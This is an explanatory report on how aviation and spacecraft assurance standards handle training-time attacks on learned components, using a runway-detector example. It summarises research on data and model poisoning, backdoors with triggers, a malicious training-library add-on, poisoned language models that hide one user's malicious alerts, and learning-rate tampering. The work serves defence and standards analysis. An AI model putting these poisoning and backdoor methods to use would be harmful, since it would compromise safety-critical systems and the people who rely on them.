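# Assurance standards for machine learning in flight software and their coverage of training-time attacks

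## Flight software, learned components and the question of coverage

Flight software runs on board an aircraft or spacecraft and is needed to operate it. Before the software may fly, its developer has to give someone outside the project good reason to trust it. Engineers call this work assurance. It consists of planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system does what it should, with more of both where a failure could do more harm.

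For ordinary software, engineers write down what the software must do, programmers write the code, and reviewers and testers show that the code meets those requirements. The behaviour of a learned component is not written by programmers but comes from a training process, which adjusts the component until its outputs match a large set of examples. Anyone who can alter the examples, the training settings or the programs that run the training can therefore change what the component does, well before the usual tests begin. Deliberate tampering of this kind is called a training-time attack. The question of coverage is whether the standards for flight software would prevent or detect such an attack.

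### From rule to evidence

Approval of an aircraft's software starts from a rule that is not specific to software. For large aeroplanes in the United States, this rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart with the same number. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises the European text as saying that on-board electronic systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable conditions.

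Because the rule is so general, regulators also publish means of compliance, which are methods they accept as showing that a manufacturer has met it. For software the usual method is the standard DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means but not the only one. A company that takes this route must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) also allows an applicant to propose another method, but the applicant must show an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for that particular product.

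How much evidence a developer needs depends on a safety assessment. The manufacturer works out how each function could fail and what would follow, then sorts these failure conditions by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out five severity classes for large aeroplanes and the tolerable average probability per flight hour for each. The assurance levels, A to E, follow these classes.

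| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10,000,000 or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; much higher crew workload | about 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
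| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | about 1 in 1,000 or less (for reference only) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The probabilities suit parts that wear out or break. A mistake in a program has no comparable failure rate because it is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. Testers cannot find every such mistake in a complex system because the system has too many possible states. The FAA therefore allows manufacturers to rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives enough confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous that work has to be. DO-178C sets out the work as objectives, activities that meet the objectives, and descriptions of the evidence. The developer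 has to satisfy every objective for the assigned level, send certain records to the regulator and keep the rest available on request.

Most of this process does not apply to spacecraft. No airworthiness regulator certifies a science probe or a communications satellite. The space agency or commercial customer that orders the mission sets the software requirements, typically by writing standards into the contract, and judges whether the supplier has met them. A government may still license the launch to protect people on the ground, but that does not amount to approving the satellite's software. A customer worried about training-time attacks can therefore add a requirement to the next contract without waiting for an international committee, but the contract may not address them at all if the customer has never considered them.

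### A camera that finds the runway

A runway detector can serve as the example for the whole chain from data to aircraft. A forward-facing camera on the aeroplane takes pictures, a learned component finds the runway in each one, and a display uses the result to guide the crew, who stay in control, as they descend.

Prototypes of such systems have flown. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe one that the Swiss company Daedalean built and studied with the FAA. In March 2021 they took it on two flights in Florida, making eighteen approaches in total, and judged that it performed well and that they understood its failures. They analysed it both as an aid to pilots and for fully autonomous landing. Airbus pursued the same idea on an airliner test aircraft. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural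 Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that the engineers turned to machine learning because hand-written rules for recognising things in images break too easily in an uncontrolled setting. Similarly, Vidot and colleagues note that nobody can define in text every way a runway may look through every sensor, in every weather and light. The developer instead collects images and assumes they will cover what the written requirements leave out.

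*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the landing system with three stages. A detector draws a box around the runway. A second stage finds the runway's corners and edges inside the box. The last stage calculates the aircraft's position from those points, which ordinary geometry can do without learning. EASA calls a unit of this kind an ML constituent, meaning one or more learned models and the data processing they need to run. The runway detector in the example is the first stage, and the other two can only work on the part of the image it selects.

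The detector's role also determines whether EASA would currently accept it. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA stated that it would initially accept only ML constituents with no items at level A or B, because methods of compliance for the most demanding objectives did not yet exist. This would exclude a detector whose unnoticed error could by itself cause a crash, but one that advises a crew who can also see the runway through the window might qualify at level C or below.

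### From images to aircraft

EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) sets out an order of work that European guidance has kept: data management, preparation of the learning process, training, verification of the trained model, implementation, and verification of the version that will fly.

Development starts with data, and the LARD data set shows how many people and files that data can pass through. Bougacha and colleagues started from 260 busy airports with nearly 980 runways. A script picks random camera positions along the approach, between 6,000 and 280 metres out, and stores them in a scenario file. Five image sources then render each scene: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators. Thirty pictures per runway from each source should have given about 30,000 images per source. The team discarded images with a camera below ground level, missing markings or similar defects,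 and kept around 110,000 across all five sources.

Every picture needs a label that marks where the runway is. Software calculates each label from the camera's position and a database of runway corners, and a corner that is only a few metres off makes the label useless. The team's original public database had errors of that size, so they photographed each runway end from above in every image source, trained a second model on 500 hand-labelled pictures to find the painted stripes at the threshold, and used its output to correct the coordinates. After that, labelling a whole source took minutes, but the labels depend on a scenario file, a coordinate database and another learned model. A wrong corner in the database, whether deliberate or accidental, spoils the label in every picture of that runway from that source.

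Next, the developer splits the data into three sets: a training set to fit the model, a validation set to help choose between versions of it, and a test set kept aside until the end. Bougacha and colleagues split their data by airport, half for training and half for testing, so that the model could not score well by memorizing particular airports.

The developer also chooses an architecture, meaning the structure of the network and its calculations, and a set of hyperparameters, the settings of the training process itself. Training then fills in the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its answers. A cost function L measures how far the model's boxes lie from the labels, and the training program changes the weights w in small steps to reduce it. In its simplest form each step is

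w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, a hyperparameter that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times. The formula also shows where an attacker could get in. The final weights depend on the examples behind L, on η and the other settings, on the code that carries out the calculation and on the weights the process started from, which often come from a model that somebody else trained. A change to any one of them can change the result.

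The developer trains the model, checks it against the validation set and adjusts the hyperparameters, repeating this until the results are good enough. The developer then freezes the weights and measures performance on the test set. Engineers usually have to convert the trained model into an inference model for the aircraft's computer, often with less precise numbers to save memory and time, and verify it again. A technician then loads it on board. For software loaded in the field, the FAA wants protection against corruption and partial loading, and a part number that technicians can verify on the equipment. These checks show that the right file has arrived intact, but a model that learned something harmful during training would also pass them.

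The whole chain, in short:

scenario files and runway coordinates → images → labels → training, validation and test sets → trained model → inference model → aircraft

Every step up to the trained model takes place in the training environment, which consists of the computers, software, storage and people that prepare the data and run the training.

### Error and tampering

Aircraft safety standards address accidents and mistakes. The FAA defines an error as an omission or incorrect action by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in development. Its definition of an external event includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". EASA's newer concept of learning assurance, which extends development assurance to data and training, also focuses on errors. EASA defines it as actions to substantiate that errors in the learning process have been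 found and corrected.

Training data contains many honest mistakes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compared a training set for camera-based landing with the range of approach positions in which the system was meant to work. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, about 64%, fell within that range. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the other 4,344, and a simple check against the declared range was enough to find them.

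An attacker who knows about that check will choose images that pass it. Evidence against error does not carry over to tampering, mainly because a reasonable spread of tests has a fair chance of finding accidental mistakes, while a competent attacker makes a change that the tests do not cover. Redundancy also gives less protection against tampering. Two computers seldom break down in the same minute, but if both run the same tampered detector, they will misread the same picture together. The FAA's method treats failures with a common cause as a single failure, so an analyst could represent this case once somebody had thought of it. Assigning it a probability per flight hour is harder, because the event depends on a person's decision.

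Security standards cover deliberate harm. EUROCAE, the European body that publishes ED-12C, says its airworthiness security process addresses "Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interaction", meaning hacking that could endanger an aircraft. The European Union also has information security rules for aviation organisations, known as Part-IS, which according to EASA became applicable in two steps, in October 2025 and February 2026. The concept paper lists safety assessment and security assessment separately, and says both are already mandatory but need extra guidance for machine learning. Neither fits a poisoned training set well. The safety engineer examines the data for mistakes, not sabotage. The security engineer looks for attackers but may consider only the aircraft, and overlook the office computer on which somebody prepared runway images two years earlier.

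Security specialists also separate attacks on training from attacks on a model's inputs. Somebody who paints misleading marks near a runway to confuse the detector attacks its input in flight, and the file on board remains as its makers intended. Such input attacks have a large literature and lie outside the question of coverage. A backdoor attack resembles both kinds. The attacker tampers with training to plant a hidden behaviour that appears only when the picture contains a chosen trigger, and later shows that trigger to the camera. This counts as a training-time attack because the trigger would do nothing without the tampering.

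### Three grades of coverage

Three questions apply to each link of the chain: what the standards require the developer to do, whether doing it would stop or reveal a deliberate change by someone who knows the procedure, and what evidence there is for the answer. The first question is about the wording of the standards, and its answer is given as one of three grades.

A standard covers training-time attacks by name if its text mentions them, whatever term it uses. The draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI does so. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, lists data poisoning (manipulation of the training data set) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components), and lists deceptive inputs separately. A standard covers the attacks by implication if it doesn't mention them but contains a general duty that extends to the training environment. Part-IS may be an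 example, since an organisation that must manage its information security risks might have to include risks to its training computers. A standard that does neither does not cover the attacks. The method in FAA's *System Design and Analysis* falls into this last group, although the document lists three aviation security standards among its related documents and so leaves the subject to them.

A grade describes only a standard's wording, not its legal force. The draft that names poisoning is a general AI standard that does not bind aircraft manufacturers, while Part-IS is law. A standard with a low grade can still be useful, because a check designed to find mislabelled images may catch a clumsy attacker.

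Much of the aviation material specific to machine learning is also still in draft. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether the existing standards suit machine learning and what a new one would need. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible working group, lists a target date of 31 December 2026 for the planned standard, ED-324. The group is also drafting a separate report on information security for AI, with the same target date. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, and EASA (2026) put a third issue of its concept paper out for comment until August 2026. In its *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA reported that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements that a regulator writes for a particular project where the general rules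 do not fit.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested that the authorities ask applicants how their data sets were "selected, labelled, protected and representative". The grading depends on the word "protected", and EASA did not specify what the data should be protected against. A manufacturer could answer by describing its backups or by providing a record of everyone who had been able to change a label, and only the second would help against an attacker. The question therefore covers training-time attacks by implication at most, and it comes from a list of suggestions that are not binding.

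## How training data, tools and borrowed models can be tampered with

Whether training data is well enough protected depends on who could reach it and what they could achieve by changing it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a vocabulary that security researchers share for describing such attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker has to control. An attack on training requires control over the training data, its labels, the source code of the learning program or the model itself. NIST uses "data poisoning" for attacks made through the training examples and "model poisoning" for attacks that change the model's weights or structure directly.

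### The attacker's problem

Data poisoning has a fairly simple mathematical form. Let D be the developer's honest data and P the examples that the attacker adds or alters. The developer trains as usual, minimising the cost L over the weights w. The attacker chooses P so that the weights that come out of this training score well on the attacker's own aim, A:

choose P to maximise A(w\*), where w\* is the w that minimises L(w; D + P)

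This is a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation because the developer's minimisation is nested inside the attacker's maximisation. The attacker's choice of P is limited. For example, the attacker may be able to alter only a few hundred images, or to change the images but not their labels.

The attacker does not need to alter the training program, because the developer's own training produces the harmful weights while running exactly as planned. Checking that the training followed its plan therefore will not reveal the attack.

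Solving the problem exactly would take a lot of computation, since scoring a single candidate P means training a whole model. NIST describes how an attacker can use less computation by designing the poison on a stand-in model and relying on it to work on the real one too, or by skipping the optimisation and mislabelling training data.

The main types of poisoning differ in the attacker's aim, A. In availability poisoning, A is the error on ordinary inputs, so the attacker wants a model that performs badly everywhere. In targeted poisoning, A is the error on a few inputs the attacker has picked. For a backdoor, A is the rate at which the model does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts a backdoor as successful only if it also preserves the model's performance on clean inputs.

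| Type of poisoning | Effect on the runway detector | Score on the test set | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Misses or misplaces runways in general | Drops clearly | Ordinary performance measurement |
| Targeted | Misplaces one chosen runway | Hardly changes | Checking the data for that runway, or a trial flight there |
| Backdoor | Misplaces a runway only when the trigger is in view | Hardly changes | Tracing where the images came from, or a test that happens to contain the trigger |

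NIST notes that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance metrics. A developer who measures accuracy on a clean test set will therefore probably catch one, even without suspecting an attacker. The same measurement reveals little about the other two types, because it averages over inputs that the attacker has left alone. Splitting the data by airport, as the LARD team did, can even help an attacker who poisons the pictures of one training airport, because that airport does not appear in the test set.

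### Where an attacker can get in

The chain starts with images that other organisations supply. An attacker could alter them at the supplier, on the way to the developer or in the developer's storage. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the same points of attack for road vehicles, including interception of data during collection. The hardest version for a reviewer to spot is a clean-label attack, in which every label stays correct. The poisoned image shows a runway where the label puts it, but also contains something the model learns to treat as a signal. NIST says clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but considers them more realistic because an attacker often has no access to the labels.

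How conspicuous the altered images are depends on the attacker's skill. Early triggers were small patches pasted onto an image. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used an image generator to add natural-looking triggers to road scenes where they had the most influence on the model. Finding painted lines on a road is similar to finding a runway, so this is some of the more relevant evidence. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) studied systems that distinguish a live face from a photograph of one. Two older methods of altering the images produced results that looked unnatural enough for an administrator to possibly notice. The paper's own method avoided this and did not significantly reduce overall accuracy, although some detectors resisted it better than others.

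An attacker can also change the labels and leave the images untouched. For the runway detector, this would require write access to the scenario files, the coordinate database or the model that corrects the coordinates. NIST points out that controlling the labels makes a targeted attack easy, because the model learns the wrong answers it is given. Degrading the whole model this way may require a large share of wrong labels.

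A developer who draws the labelled boxes over the pictures would notice a gross error. A shift of a few metres, like the unintentional errors in the LARD team's first database, is harder to see. A consistent shift is worse because testing doesn't reveal it. If somebody moves every runway's coordinates slightly in the same direction, the test labels contain the same error as the training labels, so the detector scores well by reproducing it. Only a comparison with an independent source, such as surveyed coordinates or a trial flight, would reveal the error.

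An attacker can also target the training code and the libraries it depends on, leaving the developer's files alone and tampering with something the developer installs. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for training and running models. Such programs accept third-party add-ons because no single program can support every type of chip, and they give the add-ons direct access to the numbers in memory for speed. The malicious add-on checked the training images for a hidden mark and magnified the effect of any marked image on the weights.

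According to the paper, an ordinary image backdoor needs an attacker to control about 5 to 10% of the training data, while real attackers on open data sources control less than 0.1%. With the add-on, a single poisoned image was enough for a success rate above 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, three standard sets of photographs. Five malware scanners raised no alarm because their public rules do not cover this kind of program. Digital signatures would not have revealed what the package does to the weights either, since they only show who published it.

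The attack requires access to both the software and the data. The experiments used image classifiers, which name what is in a picture without having to locate it. Rahaman and colleagues also describe attacks that need only the add-on. They cite two trusted packages that attackers have compromised, the compression tool XZ Utils and LiteLLM, a package for working with language models. An attacker with this access could also change the hyperparameters. NIST says that defending against a supplier who controls the training code or the hyperparameters "remains challenging".

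Starting from a model that someone else has trained to process images saves a developer work, because it needs fewer runway pictures to learn the new task. An attacker can exploit this without access to the developer's systems by publishing a tampered model that performs well and waiting for developers to use it. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tried this with two language models that they trained to sort security alerts into harmless and malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, falsely labelled harmless, to a set of 1,000 alerts.

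| Version | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 4B | Alice's malicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% for both |
| Trained on clean alerts | 96% | 86% | 20% and 71% |
| Trained on poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% for both |

A user comparing the poisoned version with the published one would see an enormous improvement. Only someone who also had the clean version, which a borrower normally doesn't, could see that the poisoning had lowered accuracy. The experiment is crude in other respects, since the alerts were artificial and all built alike, the poison made up about 9% of the data, and the smaller model missed most of Alice's alerts even after clean training. But the borrower's problem does not depend on those details, and it would be the same for an image model.

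Further training on clean runway pictures might weaken a backdoor in borrowed weights, but the developer cannot rely on it to remove the backdoor. NIST lists "latent" backdoors, which researchers designed to survive retraining of a network's last few layers on clean data.

Between the end of training and the freeze, the model is a file on a disk, and anyone with permission to write to that file can replace it. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on attacking models already in service, names direct changes to weights or architecture as the main alternative to poisoned data for planting a backdoor. An attacker could also train the model further in private and put it back. If this happens before the final tests, the developer tests, approves and freezes the tampered model. A recorded fingerprint of the file would expose a swap made after the fingerprint was taken, but not one made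 before.

### How little poison is enough

The largest measurements come from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text so that a trigger phrase would make the model produce gibberish. They repeated each configuration three times with different random starting points.

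Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data created a working backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. These results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data.

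Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and also when they poisoned only the fine-tuning of a finished model. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

*Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) describes a spacecraft experiment with much smaller models, run as a public competition for the European Space Agency (ESA). The competition is based on a threat the researchers identified with ESA's operations engineers. An attacker poisons a model that forecasts telemetry, the readings a spacecraft sends down about its own condition, and the poisoned model then goes through verification and certification.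 Operators have to retrain such models regularly as the mission changes, so an attacker gets more than one chance. The auditor may not be able to see the training data, for example because a subcontractor trained the model.

Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, explain how they made the poisoned models. They began with a clean forecaster of 12.7 million parameters, trained on three channels of telemetry covering 14 years. They then made 45 poisoned copies by training it a little further on data to which they had added a short pattern, the trigger, at regular intervals. Each copy had its own trigger T. If X is a stretch of normal telemetry, f_c the clean model and f_p the poisoned one, the goal was

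f_p(X) ≈ f_c(X)

f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

The two models make nearly the same forecast on normal telemetry. When the trigger appears in the input, the poisoned model predicts that the same pattern will repeat. An attacker who made the trigger resemble a known event could cause the model to forecast that event over and over. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, the spacecraft could repeatedly enter safe mode, a reduced operating state that protects it.

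The poisoned stretch was one thirtieth of the original data, or a little under six months out of the 14 years. The attack was harder than that fraction suggests. Poisoned data made up half of what the model saw during the extra training, and the team stopped each run once the trigger worked. They also discarded triggers that they could not implant properly. An attacker who could only slip data into the operator's own retraining would have less control, and might need more poisoned data or fail altogether. The experiment shows that a network of this modest size can hold a backdoor while behaving almost normally. The forecaster is meant for an operations centre on the ground, so it is not flight software, but it resembles an on-board model more than a chatbot does.

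At least the basic mechanism in the language-model evidence carries over to a runway detector, since researchers first demonstrated backdoors on images, in 2017. Being small does not obviously protect a model. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that even a linear model, one of the simplest kinds, can be open to a backdoor if it has more parameters than it needs. In that setting, a randomly chosen pattern will very probably work as the trigger.

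Controllers are also vulnerable to poisoned training data. Some learn to imitate an expert from recorded demonstrations, and in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra et al. (2025) found that small, simple edits to those demonstrations were enough to plant a backdoor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists several attacks on robot controllers that needed only poisoned data and no access to the training code.

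The figure of 250 can't be applied directly to runway images, because it counts documents of about 1,680 tokens (word fragments) each, and there is no evidence that one image has a comparable effect. Half of the LARD images is about 55,000, so 250 of them would be just under 0.5%, well below the 5 to 10% that Rahaman and colleagues give for ordinary image backdoors. These studies, none of which used an aviation model, leave open whether a fixed number of images is enough to backdoor an image detector regardless of the size of the data set. Access also differs, because language models learn from the public web, where anybody can publish a page, while a runway data set comes from a few sources that the developer has picked. An attacker would probably find it harder to get images into the data set than to produce enough of them.

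### The industry's view and the public record

Aerospace companies have raised the problem themselves. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) comes from the US trade body's cybersecurity subcommittee, whose chair and vice-chair worked at GE Aerospace and Boeing. The paper traces the safety risks of a learned component to the data set and the environment in which developers build the model, and states that "Current guidance does not provide any protection against data poisoning".

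The paper says that DO-178C, its companion standard on software tools and two airworthiness security standards may help secure the software on the aircraft but are insufficient for complete protection. It also criticizes the groups writing the new machine-learning standard for dealing only with unintentional errors. The Aerospace Industries Association wanted the first issue of that standard to cover attacks, including protection of the training environment, and warned that it might be impossible to certify a learned component without such guidance. The paper offers no experiments or incidents of its own, but the request is significant because it came from companies that would have to follow the extra requirements. The paper dates from February 2024, and EUROCAE has since begun its separate report on information security for AI.

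The space sector has gone further in describing the threat. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises the government on space programmes, keeps SPARTA, a public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft. Its entry on poisoned training data, *Modify On-Board Values* (2022, last revised March 2026), calls training data "a control surface". It lists science archives, simulated scenes and housekeeping data as places where an attacker could insert poisoned data, and notes that operators would then upload the resulting model to the spacecraft as a routine update. A related entry, *On-Board Values Obfuscation*, covers poisoning a security monitor so that it treats the attacker's later behaviour as normal. ESA has funded another catalogue, which lists data poisoning and backdoors among the nine most common AI security threats in space. Its public summary, PINEBERRY's *Graphical Introduction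 to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025), is also meant for people working in aviation.

In *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, Shigol, Peled and colleagues scored five satellite applications from published studies to rank the threats. Model poisoning was the most recurrent. The potential attackers they list include insiders and supply-chain staff, who already have legitimate access. They chose the scoring weights by judgement. The order of the threats stayed the same when they varied the weights, but the ranking is still informed opinion rather than a count of actual incidents.

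NIST describes three real cases of poisoning outside flight software: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016; mass mailings intended to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. A runway detector with frozen weights doesn't learn in operation, so an attacker would have to poison its training before the weights were frozen. A telemetry model that operators retrain on fresh data is more exposed.

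None of these works reports a poisoned model in an aircraft or a spacecraft. Shigol and colleagues cite other kinds of incidents in space, such as jamming, false signals and the hack of the satellite operator Viasat. Weber and Franke mention a demonstration called Firefly, which fooled automatic forest-fire detection by feeding false data to the sensor, without tampering with the training. Intruders have reached the kind of network on which a model might be trained. Aerospace Village, a group concerned with aerospace security, lists a rogue program that stole data from computers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in 2005. The program is not known to have altered any data.

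The lack of cases is some evidence that the attack is rare. NIST says that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. Also, few learned components are used in flight so far. But the lack of cases is weaker evidence than a clean accident record would be for a mechanical part, because operators have nothing to report if nobody has triggered a backdoor.

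## Tampering with hyperparameters and the spacecraft learning-rate experiment

An attacker who cannot reach the training images or borrowed weights may still be able to change the settings of the training run, called hyperparameters. These often take up only a few lines in a configuration file. Editing one of those lines can produce a faulty model while leaving the images, labels and program code unchanged, so a reviewer who checks only the data and the code will not find the change.

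### What the settings control

scikit-learn's *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, part of the user guide to a free machine-learning library, describes the main settings for simple models. Training minimises the sum

E(w) = (average loss over the training examples) + α · R(w)

The first term is the cost from the runway example. R(w) is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and the hyperparameter α sets the penalty's strength. Engineers call this regularisation and use it to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. They also choose the learning rate, how fast it falls during training, the number of passes through the data (epochs) and how much each class of example counts. For neural networks, they typically also choose the batch size (the number of examples used for each step) and the data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise varying the training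 images). The random seed is the number from which the program generates all its random choices.

The learning rate can do the most obvious damage, and the arithmetic is easy to follow by hand. Each training step follows the rule already given for the runway detector, here with θ for the weights, J for the cost and t for the step number:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇J(θ(t))

Suppose the model has a single weight and the cost is J = λθ²/2. This is a bowl with its lowest point at θ = 0, and λ measures how sharply it curves. The gradient is λθ, so

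θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηλθ(t) = (1 − ηλ) · θ(t)

Every step multiplies the weight by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. The weight shrinks towards zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must lie between 0 and 2/λ.

With λ = 4, the limit on the learning rate is 0.5. A rate of 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.6 at each step, and after 100 steps practically no error remains. A rate of 0.6 multiplies it by −1.4, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. After 100 steps the squared error has grown by a factor of 1.4^200, or about 10^29. An attacker could also make the rate too small. At 0.001 the multiplier is 0.996, which leaves 45% of the squared error after 100 steps, so a run that stops on schedule stops before it has converged.

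A real model has many weights, and its cost curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The sharpest curve sets the limit.

### The experiment on a simulated spacecraft

Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, tried a learning-rate attack in a flight software simulation. They used NASA's core Flight System (cFS) and On-board Artificial Intelligence Research platform (OnAIR). The cFS is an open-source flight software framework that has flown on missions such as the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. OnAIR lets researchers run learning algorithms with cFS in a simulation.

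The data came from a suborbital flight on which Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket carried landing sensors for NASA. The researchers wrote their own guidance program, so the experiment did not involve New Shepard's software. Their program scaled the sensor readings, split them into training and test sets, and trained a linear model, scikit-learn's SGDRegressor, to predict one component of the change in velocity from other velocities and angles. A guidance system could use such predictions to adjust the thrusters.

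The researchers then wrote malware that changed the learning rate to a value between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model. Scikit-learn's reference page, *sklearn.linear_model.SGDRegressor*, gives 0.01 as the default starting rate, so the malware's values were 50 to 90 times the default. Thummala and colleagues measured the damage as the mean squared error of the predictions.

| Program | Learning rate | Mean squared error (approximate) |
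|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 0.001 | 0 |
| Untampered | 0.05 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Untampered | 0.1 | 1.28 × 10^24 |
| Untampered | 0.5 | 3.46 × 10^24 |
| Tampered | 0.62 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Tampered | 0.80 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Tampered | 0.85 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Tampered | 0.90 | 8.8 × 10^25 |

Thummala and colleagues conclude that the attack totally compromises the spacecraft's navigation, but the untampered program also fails at a learning rate of 0.5, with an error of about 3.5 × 10^24. Both programs follow the same update rule, so the error depends on the learning rate η, regardless of who set it. The useful comparison is between the untampered program at 0.001, where the error is close to zero, and the tampered program at any of its rates. This comparison confirms that someone who controls the learning rate can ruin this model, as expected from the one-weight example.

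The untampered program was already failing at a learning rate of 0.05, which is surprisingly low. When a linear model takes a step on one example, the step multiplies its error on that example by 1 − η(‖x‖² + 1), where η is the learning rate and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. For training to diverge at 0.05, ‖x‖² + 1 probably had to exceed 40 for at least some readings, which suggests either many inputs or a few extreme values. This training method is sensitive to input scaling, according to scikit-learn's documentation, so the safe range of learning rates could be quite different for another model.

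The enormous size of the errors is probably due more to the library than to spacecraft. At each step, the library's training loop, archived in Debian's *_sgd_fast.pyx*, limits the derivative of the loss (here, the prediction minus the true value) to 10^12. The square of this limit is 10^24, roughly the size of the errors in the table. The developers added the limit because some combinations of hyperparameters made the numbers overflow even on normalised data, as recorded in GitHub's *Improve stability of SGDClassifier / SGDRegressor with gradient clipping*. The limit fixed that, but it also means that a runaway training run can end normally and deliver a useless model, instead of stopping with the error message that the loop gives when a weight becomes infinite.

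Nobody would put that model into service after testing it. A mean squared error of 10^25 means that a typical prediction of the change in velocity is off by about three trillion units. The researchers found the damage by measuring prediction error, which an acceptance test would also measure. In this respect the attack resembles availability poisoning, although it does not alter the training data.

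The attack also requires a lot of access. Thummala and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into the ground systems, alters the model and writes it to the spacecraft's solid-state drive, and they acknowledge that a real attack would depend on this access. Someone who can write to the drive could just as well install a model with a backdoor. Thummala and colleagues also expect attackers who can command a spacecraft to prefer blunt methods, such as deleting the model.

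The attack makes more sense against a spacecraft that trains its models on board, which Thummala and colleagues expect to become standard in the coming decades. If the spacecraft used each retrained model immediately, a single changed hyperparameter could disable it before an engineer saw the error. Testing the new model on stored data first would prevent this. The paper also suggests that an attacker could overload the on-board computer by raising the number of epochs, but the experiments did not test this.

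### Settings that leave the average alone

A more careful attacker would look for settings that barely change overall accuracy but cause failures in cases that few test images cover. Overall accuracy weights the accuracy on each class by that class's share of the test set, so if snow-covered runways make up 1% of the test images, a detector that fails on all of them loses at most one percentage point.

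There is little evidence for this kind of attack. Researchers have found that ordinary changes to training settings can harm performance on rare cases while leaving the average intact, and that an attacker who controls the randomness in training can cause this deliberately. But no one seems to have tested, for flight software or any other use, whether editing one ordinary setting can do the same to a chosen rare case.

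The learning rate can also affect how well a model resists deceptive inputs, which accuracy on ordinary images does not measure. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained image classifiers with many different settings and measured this resistance. Against attackers who designed their images on a stand-in model, a lower learning rate improved resistance by up to 64%. Their explanation is that a higher rate makes a model smoother, meaning its output changes more gradually with the input. Stand-in models are typically smooth as well, so an image that fools the stand-in is more likely to fool a smooth target.

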